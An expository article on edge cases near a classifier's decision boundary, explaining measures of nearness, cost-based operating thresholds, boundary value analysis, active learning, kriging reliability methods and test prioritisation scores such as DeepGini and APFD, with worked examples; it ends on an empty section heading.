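# Edge cases near a classifier's decision boundary and their place in safety testing

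## What is a decision boundary, and when is a case near it?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a scan as tumour or no tumour, or a camera image as pedestrian, cyclist or car. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes from one class to another. People who test classifiers for safety often call inputs close to that boundary edge cases and single them out, because a small change to such an input can change the answer and because they expect errors to be more common there. Whether errors are more common there depends partly on how closeness is measured, and different measures can rank the same inputs differently.

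### Scores, confidence and ties

Most classifiers compute a score for each class (called a "logit" in neural networks) and choose the class with the highest score. Softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 become about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The winning class's number, here 0.84, is the classifier's confidence. Confidence has the form of a probability, but softmax doesn't guarantee that answers with confidence 0.84 are right 84 per cent of the time. Checking this requires labelled data.

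*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) defines the boundary between two classes i and j as the set of inputs x for which their scores tie, f_i(x) = f_j(x). With three or more classes, a tie between i and j does not affect the predicted class if a third class outscores both. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) therefore also requires that no other class score higher. It computes exact points on the boundary and calls them flip points.

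### Three measures of nearness

The measure that takes the least computation is the score margin, the gap between the two highest class scores, which the classifier already computes for every answer. Input distance is the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the answer. A neural network's earlier layers convert the input into an internal list of numbers, called features, and the last layer computes the class scores from them. Feature distance is how far the features would have to move to change the answer.

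A linear classifier with two classes shows how a point's score relates to its distance from the boundary. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, computes a score w·x + b, and labels the input positive when the score is above zero. (One score is enough because only the difference between the two classes' scores matters.) If w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, and the score at the point (1, 1) is 3 + 4 − 5 = 2.

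To get the input distance, consider how fast the score can fall as the point moves. A step of a given length changes the score most when it runs along the direction of w, and the change per unit of length is then ‖w‖, the length of w, which here is √(9 + 16) = 5. So the distance is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖ = 2/5 = 0.4,

and the nearest boundary point is (0.76, 0.68). For two classes softmax reduces to the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which gives a confidence of about 0.88.

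Multiplying w and b by ten leaves the line where it was, so every input gets the same answer and the distance from (1, 1) to the line is still 0.4 (20/50). But the score at (1, 1) is now 20, and the confidence is within about two parts in a billion of 1. A tester looking for low confidence would pick out this point in the original model and miss it in the scaled one, although both have the same boundary.

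The distance depends on how one measures a change. The figure of 0.4 is the straight-line distance. Much of the work on perturbed images instead uses the largest change to any single input value, and by that measure (1, 1) is 2/7, or about 0.29, from the line.

Feature distance has a formula of the same kind, because the last layer of a typical network is linear in the features. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) gives the distance to the boundary between two classes as the gap between their scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The feature distance is the smallest such value over all rival classes. If the weight vectors are all equally far apart, score margin and feature distance are proportional. Otherwise, the class with the second-highest score may not be the one with the nearest boundary. Suppose class A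 scores 10, B 8 and C 7, and a unit step in the features can cut A's lead over B by at most 1 and its lead over C by at most 6. The boundary with B is then 2 away, and the boundary with C is 0.5 away.

Feature distances also have no natural unit. Jiang and colleagues point out that in a common type of network, one can multiply one layer's weights by a constant and divide the next layer's by the same constant without changing any answers. This multiplies the distances at the first of those layers by the constant. To remove the effect, they divide the distances by the spread of the features. Some authors use "feature distance" to mean something else. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measures how far an image's features lie from the centre of its predicted class, which is at most an indirect measure of how far they lie from the boundary.

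### How far the measures disagree in deep networks

The boundary of a deep network is curved, and no practical method computes the exact input distance. One approximation treats the network as linear around the input and applies the formula above, replacing ‖w‖ with the local slope of the score gap. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested this on a 12-layer network that distinguished ships from planes. It understated the distance by a factor of about 2 for images very close to the boundary, and by as much as 20 or more for more distant ones. Moving the input along the same slope until the classification flipped was far more accurate, giving distances that averaged 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point they had found. These factors may not carry over to other networks, because this one was small and took 200 numbers per picture as input instead of the full image. The advantage of searching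 until the classification flips probably does carry over, because a flip proves that the boundary is no farther away than that point.

Ngnawé and colleagues used such a search to estimate input distances for 10,000 test images per dataset and compared them with score margins on 32 networks. Developers had trained all 32 on images deliberately perturbed to cause errors, a method called adversarial training. The comparison used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures order all images identically and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks, and 0.43 and 0.28 for the other two. At 0.28, the two measures agree on which of two images is nearer the boundary about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. To catch 95 per cent of the images that a small perturbation could flip, a tester relying on the weakest network's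 score margin would also have to flag 83 per cent of the images that it could not flip. On one of the best networks, the tester would have to flag only 12 per cent of those images.

In networks trained without adversarial training, almost every input is near a decision boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 correctly classified test images and looked for the boundary in many mutually perpendicular directions around each. The boundary was close in many of these directions, and the distance grew only slowly from one direction to the next. How a network had been trained mattered much more than its architecture or accuracy. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, found that the boundary moved closer to natural images during training, even at late stages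 when the error rate was already low. A short input distance therefore doesn't by itself indicate a likely mistake, because inputs that an ordinary image network classifies correctly are normally close to the boundary.

Confidence has the opposite defect, because it stops tracking distance a short way from the boundary. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026), a paper on setting error guarantees for classifiers, describes how softmax values level off close to 1 away from the boundary, so that moderately easy and very easy inputs look alike. The paper assumes that raw scores keep growing in proportion to distance, which the correlations above support for some networks and undercut for others.

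*An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) derives bounds for one image network whose inputs lie on average 5 units from the boundary in feature space. Any input within 0.42 units of the boundary gets a confidence of at most 60 per cent, and any input at least 5.07 units away gets at least 90 per cent. A tester can use this because low confidence in that network always means a short feature distance, though high confidence does not guarantee a long one, since some inputs nearer than 5.07 units may also score above 90 per cent.

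### The operating threshold

So far, the classifier's answer has changed where two scores tie, which for two classes means a probability of 0.5. The score at which a deployed system acts is its operating threshold, and it is often set elsewhere. A fraud detector may block a payment, or a scanner may raise an alarm, at a much lower probability.

The right threshold follows from the costs of the two kinds of error. Let p be the probability that an input is positive, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Raising an alarm costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent costs p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice once p reaches

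p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN),

a rule that Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive step by step. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, p* is 1/100, or 0.01.

With a threshold of 0.01, nearness has to be measured from the boundary at that threshold. In the linear example, a probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −4.6, so the operating boundary is a line parallel to the 0.5 line and 0.92 away from it. The point (1, 1), which was 0.4 from the old line, is 1.32 from the new one. The point (0, 0.1) has a score of −4.6 and a probability just under 0.01. It would usually count as a confident negative, at 99 per cent, and a tester who searched around 0.5 would miss it, even though it is only about 0.001 units from being flagged.

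All this assumes the scores are true probabilities. If someone multiplies the weights by ten again, the line for 0.5 stays where it is but the line for 0.01 moves to within 0.09 of it, and the system misses cases it should catch. Ling and Sheng note that when the probabilities are unreliable but still rank cases well, one can instead try thresholds on labelled data and keep the one whose errors do the least total harm.

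Costs can also differ from case to case. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of card payments, where approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount and approving an honest one earns 2 per cent of it. Refusing a payment gains $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was honest. The operating boundary is therefore at a different score for each amount. It pays to refuse a $50 purchase once the probability of fraud reaches about 23 per cent, and a $1,000 purchase at under 4 per cent.

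### The model's boundary, the correct boundary and the limit of valid inputs

The task also has a correct boundary, which the model's own boundary only approximates. For example, a camera system at an airport might have to flag bags over 23 kilograms from their appearance. The correct boundary runs through the bags that weigh exactly 23 kilograms, while the model's runs through the bags whose pictures get equal scores for "over" and "under". A small suitcase full of books may weigh 30 kilograms, well over the limit, and still be confidently classified as "under".

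Errors are inputs that fall between the model's boundary and the correct one, so how near they are to the model's boundary depends on how far apart the two boundaries are. In the linear example, suppose the correct line is 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 6. Every error then lies within 0.2 of the model's line, with a confidence of at most 0.73, and a search within that distance can find them all. If the correct line is instead 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 15, errors extend to a distance of 2 and a confidence of 0.99995, and a search within 0.2 of the model's line covers only a tenth of the band between the lines. The model's scores are identical in the two cases, so a tester needs correct answers from outside the model to determine which case applies.

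The shortest route to the boundary may also leave the set of valid inputs, which are those that could arise in the intended use and that the system must handle. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that, for 7 per cent of their images, a step along the local slope went outside the permitted range of pixel values before the answer flipped. Range checks are a weak test of validity, since an array of random pixels passes them but no airport camera would produce one. Sometimes part of the input is fixed. If x₂ cannot change in the linear example, the shortest change that flips the answer for (1, 1) is 2/3 rather than 0.4. Validity is a more pressing question for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly on purpose so that the classifier errs, because an attacker can produce inputs that ordinary use would not.

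### Edge cases, corner cases, outliers and ambiguous cases

Testers use "edge case" for several of these things, and for some others. In the vocabulary of automated driving published by the British standards body BSI, *Edge case* (2022) defines an edge case as a rare but plausible value of one parameter in a scenario, and *Corner case* (2020) defines a corner case as a rare combination of two or more parameter values. Very low sun would be an edge case, and low sun on a wet road with a cyclist in white would be a corner case. BSI's first version, from January 2020, instead defined an edge case as a scenario whose extreme or rare conditions challenge the system. The survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) reports that the literature often uses the two terms interchangeably. It does distinguish edge cases from anomalies. A strange object far from the road is an anomaly but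 not an edge case, because it does not challenge the car.

Others define "corner case" and "edge case" by the training data. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) define a corner case as an input that has almost zero probability under the training data, so it stops being one once developers add enough similar cases. They object to lists of difficult scenes partly because one list counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, even though some cars on sale drive themselves only in traffic jams. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, likewise defines an edge case as anything the training data under-represent, even if it is common in the world.

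Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, also illustrates why the data-based and boundary-based senses differ. Training data form two clusters, dry roads and wet roads. A damp road falls between the clusters, and a classifier that separates wet from dry may well have its boundary nearby. A frozen road is an outlier, far from both clusters, and it can also lie far from the boundary. The linear model gives the point (100, 100) a score of 695, a distance of 139 from the boundary and a confidence indistinguishable from 1, whether or not its developers ever saw a similar input. Outliers like these become more common under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the data used to build the model.

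A case is ambiguous when competent people disagree about its correct class. The uncertainty is about where the correct boundary lies, and the model's score may be high or low. For example, a damp road could be ambiguous if the task allows only "wet" and "dry". Retraining can move the model's boundary away from the damp road, but the case would still be ambiguous.

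## Why do testers single out cases near the boundary?

Testers can give four reasons for concentrating on cases near the boundary, drawn from ordinary software testing, the geometry of errors, learning theory and structural engineering. Each reason depends on assumptions that may not hold for a learned classifier.

### Boundary value analysis in ordinary software

Boundary value analysis is a standard technique for testing conventional programs. The tester uses the specification to divide the possible inputs into partitions, which are groups the program should treat alike, and tests the values at the edges of each partition. *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus* (Hamburg and Roman, 2025) gives the example of a login name that must have between 6 and 15 characters. The partitions are lengths 0 to 5, 6 to 15, and 16 or more, so the tester tries lengths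 0, 5, 6, 15 and 16. A stricter version adds the neighbours of those values, 1, 4, 7, 14 and 17.

The technique targets a common programming mistake. Someone writing the check for short names can easily write "less than 5" instead of "at most 5". This off-by-one fault gives a wrong answer only at length 5, so a tester who picks lengths at random will probably miss it. Hamburg and Roman go through ten ways of getting the comparison wrong. Testing lengths 5 and 6 exposes eight of them. Of the other two, "equal to 5" fails at length 4 and "not equal to 6" fails at length 7.

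Testing near a boundary works only if the program behaves uniformly inside each partition, so that one test there can stand for the rest. The results must also differ visibly when an edge is in the wrong place. Hamburg and Roman give the example of a bank that charges 1 per cent on each trade, rounded to the cent, with a minimum of €1. The rule changes at €100, but at €100.01 the percentage and the minimum both give a fee of €1.00. Above €100, a test can't catch a bank that wrongly keeps charging the minimum until the trade reaches €100.50.

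Studies disagree about how well boundary value analysis works. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto, 2022) reviews several of them. An early study by Hamlet and Taylor found random testing more effective. Reid later found that boundary value analysis caught more faults than random testing on a real software project. Hubner and colleagues compared several mixtures of tests and got the best results with half on the boundaries and half inside the partitions. These findings give some reason to keep some tests away from the boundaries, even for programs with a specification.

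The technique does not carry over directly to images. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) contrasts images with a function that adds two whole numbers. Testing five values for each number (the smallest and largest allowed, their immediate neighbours and one ordinary value) gives 25 combinations. A small greyscale picture of a digit has 784 pixels, so the same method would give 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. A tester could instead set one variable at a time to an edge value, as the tool in *DSpec2Test* (2026) does, which would take only about 3,100 tests. But neither set of tests would be aimed at the boundary between a 5 and a 6, because that boundary doesn't run along the limits of individual pixels.

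Boundary value analysis is hard to apply to classifiers mainly because no specification states which arrays of pixels show a 5, or which strings of words are a threat. Zhu and Bayley (2021), in *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing*, note that the borders between classes are often unknown in programs produced by machine learning. The method also needs an order among the inputs. In Hamburg and Roman's version, anything between two members of a partition must belong to it too. If names of 7 and 12 characters are valid, so are names of 8 to 11. Pictures have no such order, and the pixel-by-pixel average of two photographs of cats may not look like a cat.

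A tester can still search for the model's boundary. Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, take two images that the network assigns to different classes and repeatedly halve the gap between them until the two classes have almost equal scores. The usual procedure, boundary value analysis, starts from the correct boundary and checks what the program does there, but this search starts from the model's boundary, so someone else must supply the correct answer.

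### Errors lie between the two boundaries

A classifier's errors lie between its own boundary and the correct one. If the two boundaries are close together everywhere, a thorough search near either one will find every error. This argument is stronger than the one from programmers' habits because it applies however the errors arose. But it fails when the model lacks a boundary it should have, or has an extra one.

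In a hypothetical example, a classifier decides from temperature alone whether a battery is safe to charge. On a temperature scale from 0 to 1, charging is safe between 0.15 and 0.60 and unsafe when the battery is colder or hotter. The table compares three models on the assumption that all temperatures are equally common.

| Temperatures the model calls safe | Where it is wrong | Share of inputs wrong | Greatest distance from an error to the model's boundary |
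| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.16 to 0.62 | 0.15–0.16 and 0.60–0.62 | 3% | 0.02 |
| Everything below 0.62 | 0–0.15 and 0.60–0.62 | 17% | 0.62 |
| 0.16 to 0.62, except 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.15–0.16, 0.30–0.40 and 0.60–0.62 | 13% | 0.05 |

The first model fits the argument, since a search within 0.02 of its boundary finds every error. The second model never learned that cold batteries are dangerous, so it has no boundary at 0.15. Its only boundary is at 0.62, and most of its errors are at least 0.47 away, where even a thorough search around that boundary won't find them. A tester with a specification would find them at once by trying temperatures on either side of 0.15.

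The third model has an extra unsafe region in the middle of the safe range. The tester with the specification misses this region because they test near 0.15 and 0.60. A search of the model's boundary finds it if the search also reaches the boundary points at 0.30 and 0.40. Image and text classifiers rarely come with a specification, so their testers usually have to start from the model's boundary. This makes them likely to miss distinctions that the model has not learned at all.

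Errors also differ in how much they add to the error rate. Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, write the excess error of a classifier G, compared with the best possible classifier G*, as

R(G) − R(G*) = ∫ |2η(x) − 1| dP(x),

where the integral covers the inputs on which G and G* disagree, P describes how often each input occurs, and η(x) is the probability that the label of x is positive. (When labels are uncertain, even G* is sometimes wrong.) For an input whose label is positive 55 per cent of the time, the weight |2η − 1| is 0.1. At 99 per cent it is 0.98. Labels are usually least certain near the correct boundary, so a mistake there tends to add less to the excess error than a mistake on a clear case. The formula treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which a safety test would not.

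### Labels near the boundary carry more information

Suppose the correct answer changes from negative to positive just once between 0 and 1, at an unknown threshold, and an expert can label any value. Confining the threshold to an interval 0.001 wide takes about 1,000 evenly spaced labels, of which only the two on either side of the threshold turn out to be needed. Bisection starts by labelling 0.5. If the label is positive, the threshold is at or below 0.5 and the next value to label is 0.25. Otherwise the next value is 0.75. Each label halves the interval, so after ten labels it is 1/1,024 wide. The labels concentrate near the threshold because only values near it are still in doubt.

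Bisection is the simplest case of active learning, in which a procedure uses the labels it already has to choose the next input to label. Passive learning uses labels for inputs chosen in advance, usually at random. Castro and Nowak work out how much active learning can reduce the number of labels needed when some labels are wrong.

The saving remains large if labels are reliable right up to the threshold. Suppose each label is correct with probability at least ½ + c. A tester can then estimate how probable each position of the threshold is, label the case at the median of that distribution, and update the estimate after each label. Castro and Nowak show that, for an algorithm of this kind, the average excess error after n labels is at most √2 · e^(−nc²/2). If labels are 90 per cent reliable (c = 0.4), 91 are enough to guarantee an average excess error of 0.001 or less, compared with about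 1,450 if they are 60 per cent reliable.

In practice, labels probably become less reliable near the threshold, because small measurement errors make the two sides harder to tell apart. Castro and Nowak describe this with a number κ, where the probability of a positive label at a distance t from the threshold differs from ½ by an amount proportional to t^(κ−1). When κ is 1, the probability jumps at the threshold. When κ is 2, which they consider the most likely case in practice, it passes through ½ in a straight line, and larger values make it flatter. For κ above 1, the excess error with n labels can shrink no faster than n^(−κ/(2κ−2)) in active learning and n^(−κ/(2κ−1)) in passive learning. The table shows how many labels it takes to cut the excess error to a tenth at these rates, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

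| κ | Active learning | Passive learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A fixed number of extra labels | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 10 times as many | 32 times as many |
| 3 | 22 times as many | 46 times as many |
| 10 | 63 times as many | 79 times as many |

As κ grows, both columns approach 100 and the advantage disappears. If an input is equally likely to get either label, the label carries no information about which side of the boundary the input is on.

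The advantage also shrinks as the number of input variables grows. With several variables, the boundary is a surface. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) describes Castro and Nowak's method, which finds where the boundary crosses each of many parallel lines, then fills in the rest by assuming that the surface is smooth. The number of lines rises steeply with the number of variables. For ten variables, κ = 2 and a boundary that has limited slope but may have kinks, Castro and Nowak's rates imply that cutting the excess error to a tenth takes about 316,000 times as many labels with active learning and 1,000,000 times as many with passive learning. The increase is about three times smaller with active learning, but it is impractical in both cases. These rates describe the worst case, and a real task may be easier. The same paper points out that nobody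 knows the smoothness or the noise level in advance.

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* proves that, for a broad family of classifiers and a standard model of noise, active learning always ends up needing fewer labels than passive learning. Castro and Nowak, however, report that in practice many active methods do well with the first few labels and then fall behind random selection. They take this as a sign that the early labels misdirected the search.

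The battery example shows how that can happen. Bisection saves so many labels because it assumes a single threshold. Its first label, at 0.5, is "safe", so it treats everything colder as safe and places every later label above 0.5. It finds the upper limit of 0.60 very accurately but never tests a cold battery, whereas 1,000 evenly spaced labels would have put about 150 in the unsafe cold region.

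### Estimating rare failures near the limit state

Structural engineers have a similar problem with a boundary called the limit state, which separates the conditions in which a structure holds from those in which it fails. A simulation takes the loads and material properties and returns a number g, which is positive if the structure holds and zero or negative if it fails. The engineer wants to estimate the probability of failure, which may be one in a thousand or far less. In the direct approach, called Monte Carlo simulation, the engineer draws perhaps a million random sets of conditions, simulates each one and counts the failures. This is impractical when each simulation is slow.

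Echard, Gayton and Lemaire (2011), in *AK-MCS*, combine Monte Carlo simulation with a cheap statistical substitute for the simulator, called a kriging model. The engineer draws the million conditions, simulates a handful of them and fits the kriging model to the results. For every other condition, the model then gives a predicted value μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. The next condition to simulate is the one with the smallest

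U = |μ| / σ.

The engineer refits the model after each simulation and stops when the model implies that few conditions are still misclassified. The engineer then estimates the probability of failure as the share of the million conditions with a negative μ.

U is the number of standard deviations (σ) between the prediction (μ) and the limit state. If μ is 0.5 and σ is 0.25, U is 2, and the chance that the sign is wrong is about 2.3 per cent under the kriging model. If μ is 4 and σ is 0.5, U is 8 and the chance is less than one in 10¹⁵. Only the sign of g affects the count of failures. If the model predicts 4 and a simulation finds 4.3, the count does not change, so simulating a point far inside either region usually adds little.

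But U is also small where σ is large, so the rule can also choose simulations where the model has little data. A classifier's score margin resembles μ but includes nothing like σ. The linear classifier described earlier gave the point (100, 100) a confidence indistinguishable from 1, whether or not its developers had any data nearby. A tester who ranks inputs by score margin is therefore using only the part of the AK-MCS rule that depends on μ.

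The rule also needs a limit on which conditions it can choose. Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, explains that U is zero everywhere on the predicted limit state, including at extreme conditions that almost never occur. A search over all conceivable conditions could run its simulations at those extremes. AK-MCS avoids this by choosing only from the random sample, which follows the probabilities expected in use. The equivalent for a classifier is to choose only valid inputs, ideally in proportion to how often they occur.

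Focusing on cases near the boundary can greatly reduce the number of simulations needed. Yeh's comparison of selection methods allowed 300 simulations for problems with 20 variables, while the random sample contained at least a million conditions. Yeh also tested structures that can fail in several unrelated ways. In one problem, failure occurs if the first variable goes above 3 or below −3, or if the second goes above 3.25 or below −3.5. The true probability of failure is 0.0035. A kriging model with no data from the region where the first variable is below −3 may predict safety there with a small σ. The selection rule then runs no simulations in that region, and the estimated probability is about 0.0022, even if the model gets the other three regions exactly right.

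Yeh found 198 runs in which the model misjudged the probability of at least one kind of failure by more than a factor of two. All 198 underestimated the total probability of failure. In 181 of them the simulation budget ran out, which is a sign to the engineer that something may be wrong. The other 17 met the stopping rule, although their estimates were between 38 and 89 per cent of the true value. The stopping rule relies on the model's own σ, so it can't detect a region where σ is small and the prediction is wrong. The runs come from benchmark problems, and Yeh calls the analysis exploratory, but the mechanism is the same as with the cold batteries. Yeh recommends that engineers check how well their simulations cover the possible conditions, whichever selection method they use.

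### The premises that the arguments share

All four arguments rely on answers being correct away from the boundaries the tester knows about. Boundary value analysis treats each partition as uniform, bisection requires a single threshold, and AK-MCS relies on confident predictions being correct. A tester can check this assumption by drawing random inputs from those far from the boundary and having people label them. If the classifier makes no errors on 300 such inputs, its error rate there is below 1 per cent with about 95 per cent confidence.

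Many errors may still occur far from the boundary, because most inputs may be there. Suppose 5 per cent of inputs are near the boundary, and the classifier gets 10 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest wrong. The error rate is ten times higher near the boundary, yet about two-thirds of all errors are far from it. A higher error rate near the boundary therefore doesn't establish that most errors occur there, which needs separate evidence.

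The arguments also depend on someone being able to supply the correct answer for an input close to the boundary. For a login name, the answer comes from a specification, and for a bridge, it comes from a simulation. For a classifier, the tester can have several qualified people label the same inputs independently, then compare how often they agree near the boundary with how often they agree elsewhere. If agreement near the boundary is close to chance, the labels there carry little information, as in the table rows with a high κ.

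Finally, the tester's measure of nearness has to identify valid inputs for which a small change flips the answer. Counting characters is enough for login names. Testers have to check the measure case by case for neural networks, because score margin tracks input distance much better in some networks than in others.

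## How are near-boundary cases picked out of existing data?

Most teams that run a classifier collect far more inputs than they can label. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) reports that labelling the millions of photographs in ImageNet took more than 49,000 people about nine years. Test prioritisation is a way to choose which inputs to label first.

The tester runs the classifier on all the unlabelled inputs, which takes little compute, and scores each one. The tester then sorts the inputs by score so that those the classifier most likely got wrong come first, and people label them in that order until the budget runs out. Developers can study the errors this reveals or use them for retraining.

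### Four scores based on the output probabilities

The simplest scores use only the probabilities p₁, …, p_N that softmax gives to the N classes.

Least confidence is 1 minus the highest probability. Margin is the highest probability minus the second highest, and examples with the smallest margins rank first. (The score margin uses raw scores instead of probabilities.) Entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely.

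DeepGini, the score that Feng and colleagues propose, is

1 − Σ pᵢ².

This score is the chance that two labels drawn at random according to the probabilities would differ. For (0.5, 0.5) it is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.50. For (0.9, 0.1) it is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18, and for (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) it is 1 − 0.16 − 0.09 − 0.09 = 0.66. The table gives all four scores for a classifier with three classes.

| Probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) | DeepGini |
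| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.57 | 0.66 |

The input in the second row is exactly on the decision boundary, but only margin ranks it first. The other scores rank the third row first because its probabilities are more spread out. So a higher DeepGini score does not always mean that an input is closer to a tie.

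The better order depends on whether the probabilities are accurate. If they are, the answer in the third row is wrong 60 per cent of the time and the one in the second row 50 per cent. Least confidence would then be the best possible ranking, because it sorts inputs by their actual chance of error. With only two classes, all four scores give the same order, because they depend only on how far the higher probability is above 0.5.

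### Measuring how early a ranking finds errors

Researchers usually compare rankings by the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. Suppose a list has n inputs, of which k are errors, and the errors are at positions o₁, …, o_k. Then

APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + o_k) / (kn) + 1/(2n).

For example, if ten inputs include errors at positions 1 and 3, the APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. With the errors at positions 1 and 2 it would be 0.90, and at positions 9 and 10 it would be 0.10. A random order gives 0.50 on average. Papers often multiply these values by 100.

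A perfect ranking doesn't reach an APFD of 1, because the errors themselves take up places at the top of the list. The maximum for k errors among n inputs is 1 − k/(2n), which is 0.95 if a tenth of the inputs are errors and 0.75 if half are. Feng and colleagues rescale their results so that the best possible ranking gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Other papers report the unscaled value, so an APFD of 0.75 can be the best possible score on one test set and well below the best on another.

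APFD also averages over the whole list, although most testers will label only a small part of it. A second measure, test relative coverage, divides the number of errors found by the number that a perfect ranking would have found with the same number of labeled inputs. If there are 500 errors and testers find 120 of them in the first 200 inputs, the result is 120/200, or 0.60. If they label 1,000 inputs and find 350 errors, the result is 350/500, or 0.70.

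### Neuron coverage and surprise adequacy

Earlier methods used the network's internal activations. Neuron coverage adapts a measure from conventional software testing, the share of a program's code that its tests execute. In the simplest form, an input "covers" a neuron if the neuron's output exceeds a chosen level, and testers first run the inputs that cover more neurons. Surprise adequacy instead measures how much an input's activations differ from those of the training data. One version divides the distance from the input to the nearest training example of the predicted class by the distance from that example to the nearest one of any other class.

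Feng and colleagues found neuron coverage too coarse to rank thousands of inputs. On a test set of 10,000 handwritten digits, 22 images gave as much coverage as the whole set under one definition, and 5 did under another. The remaining images added no coverage, so they could not be ranked by it. DeepGini had a rescaled APFD of 0.984 on these digits, and no coverage method exceeded 0.66.

In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) repeated the comparison with 39 methods. They ran every experiment 100 times, training a new network each time, because chance differences in training can change the results. The table shows APFD, multiplied by 100, on three of their four datasets. The "corrupted" columns are for test sets that also contain altered inputs, such as blurred images or reviews with typing errors.

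| Method | Digits | Digits, corrupted | Small photographs | Photographs, corrupted | Film reviews | Reviews, corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepGini | 98.2 | 87.8 | 70.9 | 68.9 | 73.5 | 68.9 |
| Least confidence | 98.2 | 88.1 | 70.8 | 68.8 | 73.5 | 68.9 |
| Surprise adequacy (distance version) | 92.5 | 69.7 | 61.2 | 57.9 | 66.2 | 65.2 |
| Best of eight neuron-coverage methods | 56.9 | 70.4 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 60.1 | 54.0 |

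Margin and entropy were within one point of DeepGini in every column. Weiss and Tonella found no statistically significant difference between DeepGini and the simpler least confidence score. Ranking the digits took about a second with either score and almost 18 minutes with the distance version of surprise adequacy.

Weiss and Tonella also built their test sets differently. Feng and colleagues had added adversarial examples to theirs, which Weiss and Tonella argue favours scores based on probabilities. Many attacks make the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, which leaves the image just past the boundary with two classes almost tied, so any score based on near-ties easily picks it out. With corrupted digits in place of adversarial ones, DeepGini's APFD was more than ten points lower.

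Later work has mostly confirmed that simple scores are hard to beat. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 existing methods on six datasets, each in a clean, a corrupted and an adversarial version. Margin and entropy had an average rank of 5.8 across the 18 cases. Only one of the more elaborate existing methods for analysing failures did as well, and it ran on only nine of the cases. Neuron coverage generally did badly again, although one version was the best method on adversarial pictures of house numbers. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, still lists how coverage relates to the aims of testing as an open problem.

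The simple scores do not always work well on adversarial images, however. On three of the adversarial image sets in Li and colleagues' comparison, DeepGini's APFD was between 49.6 and 51.6, about the same as a random order. A likely reason is that some attacks keep altering an image after the classifier's answer has changed, which can push the image far past the boundary. Feng and colleagues also used three of the attack methods, and DeepGini did very well in their study, so an attack's settings may matter as much as its method.

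### Many errors can have the same cause

All these measures count every wrong answer separately. If a classifier confuses trucks with cars whenever the background is snow, the top of the list may fill up with pictures of trucks in snow. Labelling fifty of them would improve the APFD but reveal only one problem.

*DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) therefore selects a set of images that are varied and that the classifier is uncertain about. It measures uncertainty by the set's average DeepGini score. To measure variety, it uses a separate image network to turn each image into a list of features, then computes the squared volume of the shape that the lists span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square of area 1, so their variety score is 1. Two more similar images, with features (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28), score only 0.28², or about 0.08. A search algorithm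 looks for sets that do well on both measures.

The paper counts distinct problems by grouping the misclassified images by similarity and treating each group as one fault. By this count, its method was the best in every comparison, beating the second-best method by up to 4 percentage points. The groups only estimate the underlying causes, since similar images can fail for different reasons. But the method addresses a weakness of ranking inputs one at a time, and it needs no access to the classifier's training data or internal workings.

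### Confident errors and calibration

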